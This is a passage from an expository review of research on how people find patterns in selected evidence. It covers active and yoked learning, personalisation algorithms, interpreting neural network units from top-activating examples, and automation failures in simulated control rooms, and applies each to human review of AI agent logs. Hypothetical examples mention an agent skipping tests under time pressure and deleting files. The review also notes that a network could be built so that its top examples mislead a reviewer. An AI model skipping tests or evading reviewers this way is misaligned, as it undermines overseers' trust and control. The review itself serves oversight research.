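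*Children Learn Better When They Select Their Own Data*, by Sim, Tanner and colleagues, describes a 2008 study in which Castro and colleagues found that noise reduces the benefit of choosing examples. Adults saw "alien eggs" that ranged from smooth to spiky. Smooth eggs usually hatched into birds and spiky ones into snakes, and participants had to find the level of spikiness that separated the two. People who chose which eggs to hatch located this point more accurately than people who saw random eggs, but only when the eggs hatched fairly predictably. A reviewer of agent logs may face a lot of similar noise. If deadlines raise the rate at which an agent skips tests from 10% to 30%, any one job gives very little evidence of that effect.

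Noise does not always remove the benefit, though. The antennas in the 2010 experiment also sometimes picked up the wrong channel, most often near the boundary. Active students increasingly placed their examples there, yet they still did better than the others.

Sim and colleagues tried a version without noise on 64 seven-year-olds. The children saw a row of 13 worms arranged by size and had to work out which lived in a green house and which in a blue one. In the last of four rounds, children who chose which worms to learn about classified 98.6% correctly, compared with 95.4% for children who saw random worms. Across all rounds, the averages were 93.5% and 92.4%, which is not a reliable difference. Both groups scored close to 100%, so choosing the worms could not have improved scores much. The study also had no yoked group, so it cannot show whether the better final score came from better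 evidence or from the act of choosing.

The antenna result has held up fairly well. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank repeated the task online in 2016 with labels that were always correct. In their first experiment, 52 people learned a one-feature rule, and those who designed their own antennas beat the passive group by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 2014 article. A second experiment, with 196 paid sessions across six groups, added the diagonal boundary and a yoked group. Active learners did better than passive and yoked learners on both kinds of category.

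The three reports differ on the diagonal boundary. According to MacDonald and Frank, the 2014 article found no benefit from choosing there, but the 2010 report and their own experiment both did. Timing might explain part of the difference. In 2010, the active students' lead on this boundary shrank over time. The 2014 experiment ran for eight blocks, but the second online experiment stopped after two, so it would have captured only the early lead. The idea that choosing helps only with rules people can state is therefore less certain than the finding, supported by all three reports, that yoked learners gain little from someone else's choices.

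MacDonald and Frank also tested whether seeing random examples before choosing helps. In a third experiment, with 176 paid sessions, some people designed their own antennas in the first block and saw random ones in the second, while others did the reverse. Those who began with random antennas improved more between blocks. They also chose examples closer to the boundary than the other group had, having already seen 16 labelled antennas and probably formed a rough rule to test. The benefit appeared smaller on the diagonal boundary, though the evidence for that difference was marginal. If the result carries over to logs, Ines should read a random batch before following hunches.

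Both kinds of category used the same drawings, which participants judged by eye. The categories differed in whether the rule could be put into words, so the experiments didn't compare perceptual with symbolic material. Both sorts of rule occur in both sorts of material. An X-ray reader can follow a rule such as "report any spot above a certain width", and an agent's logs can contain a diagonal boundary, for instance if the agent skips tests once some combination of repair size and time pressure passes a threshold. But a reviewer of logs can write the two numbers down and plot them, which a student looking at a briefly displayed antenna can't do. The antenna experiments therefore don't show how much choosing the examples would help someone who reads text or numbers.

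Markant (2019) cautions in *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning* that evidence on whether self-directed learning works in real-world settings is mixed.

### Predicting without choosing

Yoked learners may do worse because the examples do not fit their hypotheses or because they are less involved. Better-matched examples should close the gap only in the first case. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tested this with 95 children aged five to seven at a science museum in Germany. All of the children saw the same sequence of trials, which none of them chose, and the groups differed only in who predicted the outcome.

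In each trial, a child saw two spheres and learned which would push aside more water when fully submerged. The answer depends only on size, but most young children think material or weight matters. Children in the active group made their own prediction before they saw the result. Children in the yoked group watched another, fictitious child's prediction and pressed the same button to confirm it.

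In an ordinary yoked design, the partner might make predictions that baffle the watching child. To avoid this, Brod and colleagues generated the fictitious child's predictions with a Bayesian model, which starts from a set of beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability after each result. They used a pretest to estimate what each yoked child believed and assigned the child to the closest of six belief profiles. The predictions the children watched agreed with those of a fully individual model 94.6% of the time. The method assumes that children learn roughly as the model does, and the model did predict 80.4% of the active children's answers.

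The active children still did somewhat better:

| | Active | Yoked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest, share correct | 45% | 41% |
| Posttest, share correct | 91% | 81% |
| Transfer test, share of points | 75% | 67% |
| New objects, out of 6 | 4.22 | 3.65 |
| Marking water levels, out of 12 | 9.27 | 8.58 |
| Stating what matters, out of 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 |

The last three rows show the parts of the transfer test. Only the part with new objects showed a significant difference by itself. The last part asked children to say what determines how much water an object displaces. This is the closest to what a reviewer has to do when reporting a pattern, but the active group's lead on it was not significant.

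The other differences were also modest, at 0.45 standard deviations on the posttest and 0.36 for transfer. Brod and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance and used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The transfer result had a p-value of 0.040, which would be 0.08 in a two-tailed test. The active group did not improve significantly more than the yoked group from pretest to posttest, perhaps because both ended close to the maximum score.

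The active children also reported feeling more in control of the task (4.21 versus 3.71 on a five-point scale), but not more motivated. Brod and colleagues suggest that this sense of control explains part of the benefit. Children who felt more in control scored higher on the posttest, but sense of control was not significantly related to transfer test scores.

The study suggests that committing to an answer can help a little even when someone else has selected the evidence. If adults who review logs benefit similarly, Paul might learn more by guessing whether the agent skipped a test before he sees the program's label. This would be much easier than giving him control over the selection, but he still would not see the logs that the program withheld.

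### An algorithm that selects for clicks

In the experiments above, the examples came from another learner, a random draw or a fixed sequence. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner used an algorithm that adapted its choices to each participant. They recruited 343 people online and analysed data from 200, according to Dolan's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (2025). Participants had to learn eight categories of invented crystal-like "aliens". Each alien had six visual features, including brightness, curvature and the radius of a circle. Grey boxes hid the features, and participants clicked on a box to see what was behind it.

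The experiment had five groups. A control group saw creatures in random order and was told to open every box. An active group chose freely which categories to study. In the other three, a personalisation algorithm chose the creatures. In one of these three, it also revealed the features in a set order, starting with those the participant had opened most often.

The algorithm imitated the recommendation system of a video site, which looks for clips that a user is likely to watch. Here the equivalent of watching a clip was opening boxes. For each feature, the program kept an estimate of how likely the participant was to open it. If the participant had opened the feature on k of the first n creatures, the estimate was

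(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who had looked at brightness on 9 of the first 10 creatures would have an estimate of 10/12, or about 0.83. For each of 32 creatures, the program used the six estimates and the creature's features to predict how many boxes the participant would open. It had learned to make this prediction from the active group's behaviour. On each trial, it drew one creature at random from the 12 with the highest predictions, favouring those with higher predictions. It then used the participant's clicks on that creature to update the estimates before choosing the next one.

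Personalisation narrowed what people saw. In the main analysis, which covered two ways of arranging the categories, 109 of the 120 participants in the personalised groups never saw at least one of the eight categories, while everyone in the active group saw all eight. The algorithm was meant to find creatures on which people would open as many boxes as possible, yet Dolan reports that people in the personalised groups opened substantially fewer features than active learners. They also concentrated on fewer features as the session went on.

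After the learning phase, participants sorted new creatures into the eight categories. Bahg and colleagues measured how far each person's pattern of right and wrong answers was from a perfect one. They calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. All six comparisons with the control group favoured the hypothesis that personalisation distorted the categories, with Bayes factors of about 4 to 30.

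The evidence was weaker for the plain percentage of correct answers, with factors between about 1.4 and 10. For one of the two arrangements, none of the three factors reached 3.2, the conventional threshold for substantial evidence. In another test, participants judged whether two creatures belonged to the same category, and most of the comparisons were inconclusive. In a third arrangement of categories, which the main article left out, the personalised groups did about as badly as the control group, which kept confusing neighbouring categories. The task was probably too hard to show any effect of personalisation. Together, the results suggest that the algorithm changed which categories people confused, but they give less support to the claim that it made people much less accurate overall.

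Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Those in the personalised groups often gave high ratings when they were wrong, especially about creatures from categories they had rarely or never seen. *The effects of personalization on category learning*, an earlier presentation of the experiment by Bahg, Day and colleagues, suggests a possible reason. If people assume that the features they have not looked at resemble those they have, an unfamiliar creature will seem familiar. For oversight, this overconfidence may matter more than the loss of accuracy, because a reviewer who mistakes a new kind of log for a familiar one has no reason to ask for more examples of it.

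People in the experiment learned badly when the program selected creatures for predicted clicks and, in doing so, withheld whole categories. This does not show that people learn badly whenever a machine selects their examples. A computer also selected the control group's creatures, at random, and that group did about as well as the people who chose for themselves. The data favoured no difference between these two groups by a factor of about 4 for one arrangement of categories and about 2 for the other.

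Two more groups would help identify the cause of the overconfidence. One would learn from an algorithm that adapts to the participant but aims for variety, which Dolan reports the researchers themselves suggest. The other, a yoked group, would see a sequence personalised for somebody else. If the yoked group became just as overconfident, the narrow range of examples would be enough to explain the effect. If it did not, the match between the examples and the person's own habits would be part of the cause.

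A program that flags suspicious logs has a different aim from one that maximises clicks, and if its rule is fixed, what reviewers open doesn't affect what it flags. But some filters learn from what reviewers do, which makes them more like the algorithm in this experiment. If Paul tends to open logs about deleted files and the filter treats each opening as a sign of relevance, it will send him more of them, and he may come to think that deletions are the agent's main fault.

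Automated selection could also do better than a person's own choices if it were designed to teach. Brod and colleagues note that knowledgeable teachers can direct learners to the most helpful evidence, and that children in classrooms often gain more from explicit instruction than from hands-on activities. If a program had already identified the size of repair at which the agent starts to skip tests, it could show Paul jobs on either side of that size, and two logs might be enough. The yoked students in the antenna task learned little from much the same kind of examples, perhaps because nobody had told them what the examples were meant to test. Paul would probably need the program to show him the question being tested along with the logs.

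## Experiments on reading neural networks from automatically selected examples

Researchers who study neural networks often work as Paul does, looking for what examples selected by software have in common. A neural network consists of many small units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, for every input. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers use software to run the network on thousands of images or sentences and display the few, usually about ten, that give that unit its highest activations. A person then looks at these top-activating examples and names what they share, such as dog faces or dates.

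Working out what a unit in a neural network responds to from automatically selected examples is pattern detection, because no single example is enough to tell. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, as in a case from *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the cause might be the bird or the branch. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so many experiments ask people to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs. The experiments compare ways of selecting examples, and none includes a group that searched the whole collection by hand. They can therefore show how well people find patterns in machine-selected evidence, but not whether people would do better by gathering it themselves.

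### Predicting a unit's response to new images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which photographs activate units in Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies photographs. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, with two new photographs between them. They had to choose the new photograph that also activated the unit strongly and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. They then learned the right answer.

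The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images called feature visualisations. A program typically makes a feature visualisation by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Supporters of the method expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit responds to, whereas a photograph also contains whatever else was in the scene.

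The ten participants in the first experiment did better with photographs. They chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 82% for synthetic images and close to the guessing rate of 50% when they had no reference images. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they were more confident in them. Because participants had to pick one of two images, being readier to say yes could not raise their scores. For a choice of this kind, sensitivity is

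d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

which gives about 2.0 for photographs and 1.3 for synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task online with more than 1,900 people and nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all nine networks. For two of the networks, the researchers then took the test images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extreme end,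 without changing the reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all other images do. The activations also tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top that might reflect different behaviour. Participants had apparently learned what the most extreme images look like but not much about how the unit responds in general.

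Even the 80% overstates what people learned from the top examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another. Colin and colleagues attribute the higher scores to elimination, because participants could reject a photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

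In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of an image activates a unit in a neural network. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that a unit responds to dogs' eyes would pick the copy in which the eyes were visible.

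People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 67% of the time with them, whether the references were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. A rule that ignored the references and picked the copy with its main object still in view scored 63%. Careless online workers probably do not explain the poor scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better. The top examples were enough for people to recognise more images of the same kind, but they added little to people's ability to say what in those images the unit responds to.

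### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Text shows more clearly how top examples can mislead, because a reader can state the pattern in words and check it against another collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a 2018 language model. They ran it on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron, or unit.

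The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer had a clear theme within each collection of text, but the theme differed between collections. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in a sample of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of the collections would have found the neuron easy to read and had no reason to doubt that reading.

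To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Some sets came from single neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
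| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

With 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the difference between 80% and 82% means nothing. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron encodes a concept any more than an arbitrary mixture does:

P(pattern | neuron) / P(pattern | random direction) = 0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 1

The annotators saw far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining these. But the patterns were usually specific to one collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets.

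Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where sentences on similar topics lie close together. Ranking sentences by a neuron's activation orders them by how far they lie in one direction, and the farthest points are often in the same neighbourhood. The annotator correctly identifies the topic of that neighbourhood but mistakes it for the meaning of the direction. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest neighbourhood differs between collections.

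### Why the highest-scoring examples mislead

Top examples can mislead even when a unit responds to one simple thing. Suppose a collection of 50,000 images has 20,000 animals in total and 2,000 black-and-white patterns without stripes, such as chessboards. A unit responds to black-and-white stripes, and 1,000 of the images activate it. Of these, 100 are zebras, which have the boldest stripes and score highest. The other 900 are piano keys, shirts and pedestrian crossings. The top nine images are all zebras, and at least four descriptions fit them.

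| Description | Top nine that fit it | Activating images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 9 of 9 | 10% | 100% |
| Animals | 9 of 9 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Black-and-white patterns | 9 of 9 | 100% | 33% |
| Black-and-white stripes | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |

A person who sees only the top nine examples cannot tell which of these descriptions is correct, however carefully she looks. She would naturally answer "zebras", which misses nine-tenths of what activates the unit. As with the filtered logs earlier, the selection has removed the cases she would need to compare the descriptions.

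A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, with the top nine examples showing only one of them. The collection itself can be biased, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as a drawback of this method. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), it would also be easy to deliberately build a network whose top natural images for a unit do not match what that unit usually responds to. This matters for oversight when a network's developer has a reason to hide something from its reviewer.

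### Examples from the rest of the range

Random draws from the 1,000 activating images would soon rule out "zebras" and "animals", because nine images in ten would show something else. But the chance that nine such draws contain no zebra at all is

0.9^9 ≈ 0.39

so the person might never see what activates the unit most strongly. A mixture avoids both problems. For the descriptions in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models received up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. Many researchers still use only the top of the range, however. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a procedure that bases each description on the ten highest-scoring sentences.

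All 1,000 activating images fit "black-and-white patterns", so showing the person more of them cannot rule that description out. The person needs to see a black-and-white pattern that leaves the unit inactive, such as a chessboard, and nine random draws from the 49,000 inactive images would include one only about 31% of the time. Near misses are more efficient than random draws. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses them to test finished descriptions, by adding examples that activate a similar feature but not the one described.

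Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top ten sentences, sorting sentences into five bands by activation and counting how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, but a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

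*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a language model's descriptions of features scored significantly better when the model saw examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest activations. Another language model scored the descriptions, so the result may not hold for people.

People may find it harder to use examples that activate a feature less strongly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed readers five short texts, four of which activated the same feature at a similar strength, and asked them to pick out the fifth. Across 56 features, human accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% when the four texts came from the top of the activation range. The readers were the two researchers, so other people might score lower.

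The task measures whether someone can see that items belong together. They don't have to name the reason, which can be superficial. In a similar test on features from a protein model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored 36%, while a language model scored 34%.

So the weaker examples contain information that the top ones lack, but each is harder to read. None of these human experiments keeps the number of examples fixed while varying only which part of the activation range they come from. Borowski and colleagues came closest. Accuracy rose when they added weakly activating images, but some of that gain may have come from participants ruling out the wrong answer. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares top images alone with top and bottom images together, using a language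 model as the judge.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Paulo and Belrose's test used text features of this kind. Colin and colleagues used lists of up to 7,680 image features, with 38 active at a time, and analysed answers from 377 people about features from six networks.

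Participants saw nine top photographs, heat maps of where the feature was active in each, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature appeared in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, median scores ranged from 71 to 86 across networks. In the other task, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Confidence did not reliably indicate understanding. People were most confident, at 3.68, about a network called DINOv2, even though its features had the lowest scores on the clicking task and the least agreement between people's descriptions. Six networks are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result shows that people can find a set of examples clear and still interpret it differently.

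Neither task would expose the zebra error. In the clicking task, participants mark where a feature appears but don't judge whether it is present. Colin and colleagues scored the written descriptions by their similarity to the same nine top images participants had seen, so "zebras" would score at least as high as "black-and-white stripes".

Other studies collect only opinions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students were asked whether a feature was interpretable and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". Since people saw patterns in 82% of random directions in BERT, a "yes" is weak evidence that anyone could predict what the feature will do.

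### Descriptions written by a machine

Human reading is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named the concept behind a feature from five top images and then predicted its activations on new ones. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features. At that rate, one person would need 1,600 hours for 7,680 features. Researchers therefore often have a language model read the examples and write a description, such as "names of rivers". The reviewer then receives a pattern the model has already found, as Paul does when he reads a summary.

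According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to check such descriptions is to show people the top examples and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. It does not test whether the description covers weaker activations, or whether all inputs that fit the description activate the unit. All four descriptions in the zebra example would get a perfect score.

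*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives eight examples of the second kind of failure. Each feature's description scored above 0.9 out of 1 in automated tests, but none of the new text written to match the description activated the feature. For three of the eight, this may have been because of how the new passages began.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described concept across all inputs. People then have to label ordinary inputs as well as top ones, and their mistakes become a serious problem. Online raters in a small trial were wrong 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images contain lizards, one rater would correctly label 87 of them and wrongly report lizards in about 1,287 others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image contains a lizard after one rater says so is

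(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

If raters err independently, the probability rises to about 0.31 when two agree and 0.75 when three do. Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings this way and concentrate them on the most informative images. They estimate that doing both cuts the cost by a factor of about 150.

Most other recent studies use people to check whether a language model is a good substitute for human annotators. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators wrote descriptions and predicted activations for 30 features, as the model had, and agreed with it 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of 40 machine-written interpretations, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the system's in 38 and 37 cases respectively. These results support using models to save labour, but they cannot show that the descriptions are right, because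 a person and a model given the same misleading examples may make the same mistake.

### Choosing one's own examples

No published human study appears to compare people who choose their own examples of a unit or feature with people who are given examples. Recent experiments vary other things; *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for instance, gave 24 experts descriptions in two formats. Some software lets people search for themselves. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 computer science students looked for features that matched a concept and tested them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants ranked and filtered features to find those associated with a classifier's mistakes. Both studies were designed to evaluate a tool, not to measure the effect of choosing.

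A yoked experiment would be easy to run. One person in each pair would type sentences and see how strongly each activates a neuron, while the other would see the same sentences and activations. Someone who suspected that neuron 221 responds to song titles could type a song title outside a question, or a question about a film, and see the neuron's response within seconds. Other groups could receive top examples or a mixture from the whole range. Everyone would then predict the neuron's response to new sentences from several collections.

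If the antenna results carry over, the yoked partner would gain less from those sentences than the person who chose them. People who choose their own examples could still go wrong, for instance by testing the hypothesis "zebras" only on more zebras and never on a piano keyboard.

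## Simulated control rooms and cockpits

When automation breaks down, the person who relied on it has to work from the raw evidence again. Experiments with simulated aircraft, power plants and life-support systems recreate this situation. People work with an automated aid for a while, and then the experimenter switches it off or makes it give a wrong answer. Return-to-manual performance is how well they do the task unaided after the failure. If they do worse than before they had the aid, or do worse when more of the task had been automated, that is evidence of an out-of-the-loop effect.

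In most of these experiments, operators must notice a fault and name its cause. A fault may appear as a combination of several readings rather than a single target, but operators usually learn the possible faults in training. The experiments therefore measure recognition of known faults more than discovery of new patterns. The displays mix numbers, graphs and moving symbols, so the experiments do not separate symbolic from perceptual material.

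### Taking over from an expert system

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge, and varied how much control the operator kept. After the expert system failed, participants took longer to make decisions, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the loss was greatest in a group that used a "consensual" expert system, which acts once the operator agrees.

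Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who only has to agree with a decision can follow it without working out the situation behind it. The yoked learners in the antenna task may have had a similar problem. But the expert system took over decisions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a machine only collects the evidence and a person decides.

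Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided the work more finely. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and paid penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment had ten levels of automation, which assigned four functions to the person, the computer or both. Five of the levels show how the scheme worked:

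| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In some trials, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to work by hand. In others, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked the students what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

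While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies. In a later report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that help with carrying out actions also made recovery after a failure harder.

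Monitoring is the function closest to automated evidence gathering, but the ten levels do not isolate it. The human and the computer share the monitoring at every level between the two extremes. The step from manual control to action support changes both who monitors and who carries out the actions.

An operator might stay in the loop by working manually part of the time. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested this with 30 people at five of the levels of automation, with the automation running for between 0% and 100% of the session. How long the automation ran had little effect on performance or situation awareness compared with the level of automation.

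### Two experiments on a life-support system

Two later experiments used nearly the same simulation and came to different conclusions. Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, air pressure and other conditions in range automatically. When a part failed, the participants had to find the cause and get the system working again.

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three aids. The least automated was a computerised guide to finding faults. The middle one diagnosed the fault and recommended a way to recover, and the most automated also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The aid failed completely in a tenth of the trials, which slowed fault identification more in the middle group than in the most automated one. The delay therefore did not keep growing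 with the degree of automation, though automation may still have had drawbacks.

Lorenz and colleagues explain the result through information sampling, meaning which readings the operators chose to inspect. Operators with the most automated aid did not have to carry out recoveries while it worked, and they used the time to examine the fault, so when the aid failed, they had more practice in assessing faults.

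Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on a revised version of the simulation and put 14 in each of four groups. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three groups worked by hand for the first 40-minute block, with an aid for the next three, and by hand again for the last. All three aids gave a diagnosis. The second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried them out once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Near the end of the aided period, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis.

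| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis and automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range with the aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen, last block against first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

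The last row is the evidence for an out-of-the-loop effect. Practice improved manual control in the two groups that had performed the actions themselves, but not in the group whose aid had carried them out. The effect was weak and became significant when the researchers pooled the first two groups and compared them with the third.

Diagnosis did not suffer in the same way. Participants in the aided groups identified faults faster in the last block than in the first, even though the aid had diagnosed the faults for two hours in between. This may be because they kept checking its diagnoses. The simulation hid each reading until the operator clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings people had opened. With a working aid, participants opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnosis. They were still doing much of the diagnostic work, perhaps because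 their instructions warned them to check.

Over time, participants opened fewer readings that were relevant to a fault but not essential for confirming the diagnosis. This saves time when the fault is known, but it could make an operator less likely to notice something that no known fault explains. The experiment did not test this. Participants also checked less when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. On the complex faults, the group with automatic action skipped the most steps.

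The most automated aid led to more examination of the fault in one experiment and less in the other, possibly because the two aids differed in when they acted. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the aid waited a fixed time for a veto, so operators could not speed up the repair by agreeing early. In the later experiment, the aid acted as soon as the operator confirmed, so every extra check delayed the repair. By the threshold rule for opening sources, people should check more with the first aid, because checking during the wait did not delay the repair. However, neither experiment varied the waiting time by itself, and Manzey and colleagues note that strong practice effects also make the earlier result hard to interpret.

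### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 who worked by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to open the readings does not explain their mistake.

Participants who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

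Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what they had noticed when judging a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student filled in a questionnaire about what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who gave the right answer, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

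Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Their evidence is suggestive, but the sample is tiny and participants were questioned after they had decided. Someone who had noticed a low flow might have misremembered it as normal after accepting a diagnosis that implied normal flow.

Either way, a record of what a reviewer opened is poor evidence of what the reviewer understood. If Paul opens the source behind every summary but expects each summary to be right, he may miss the contradiction, and counting the logs he opened would not reveal that he missed it.

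Of the 44 students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an early failure. Those who had seen one also kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0%. In the longer sessions, their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check less. These results support planting known errors in a reviewer's work, at least when the natural errors resemble the planted ones.

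### Eighteen experiments combined

Experiments of this size can easily produce conflicting results by chance. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and few reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis converted their results to ranks.

They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more at a stage or reaches a later one. The scheme can't rank a machine that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage. For example, it doesn't determine whether a filter that withholds 95% of the logs is more or less automated than a program that withholds nothing but mildly recommends an action. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

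The meta-analysts then ranked the conditions by outcome. Two conditions got different ranks if the difference between them was statistically significant and tied ranks if it was not. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. The version that allows for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

Here C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and B is the number that differ in outcome.

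The manual control results from Manzey and colleagues show how this works. Three aids make three pairs, and all of them differ in degree of automation, so A is 3. The two less automated aids tied on later manual control, and both did better than the third, so B is 2, D is 2 and C is 0:

τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

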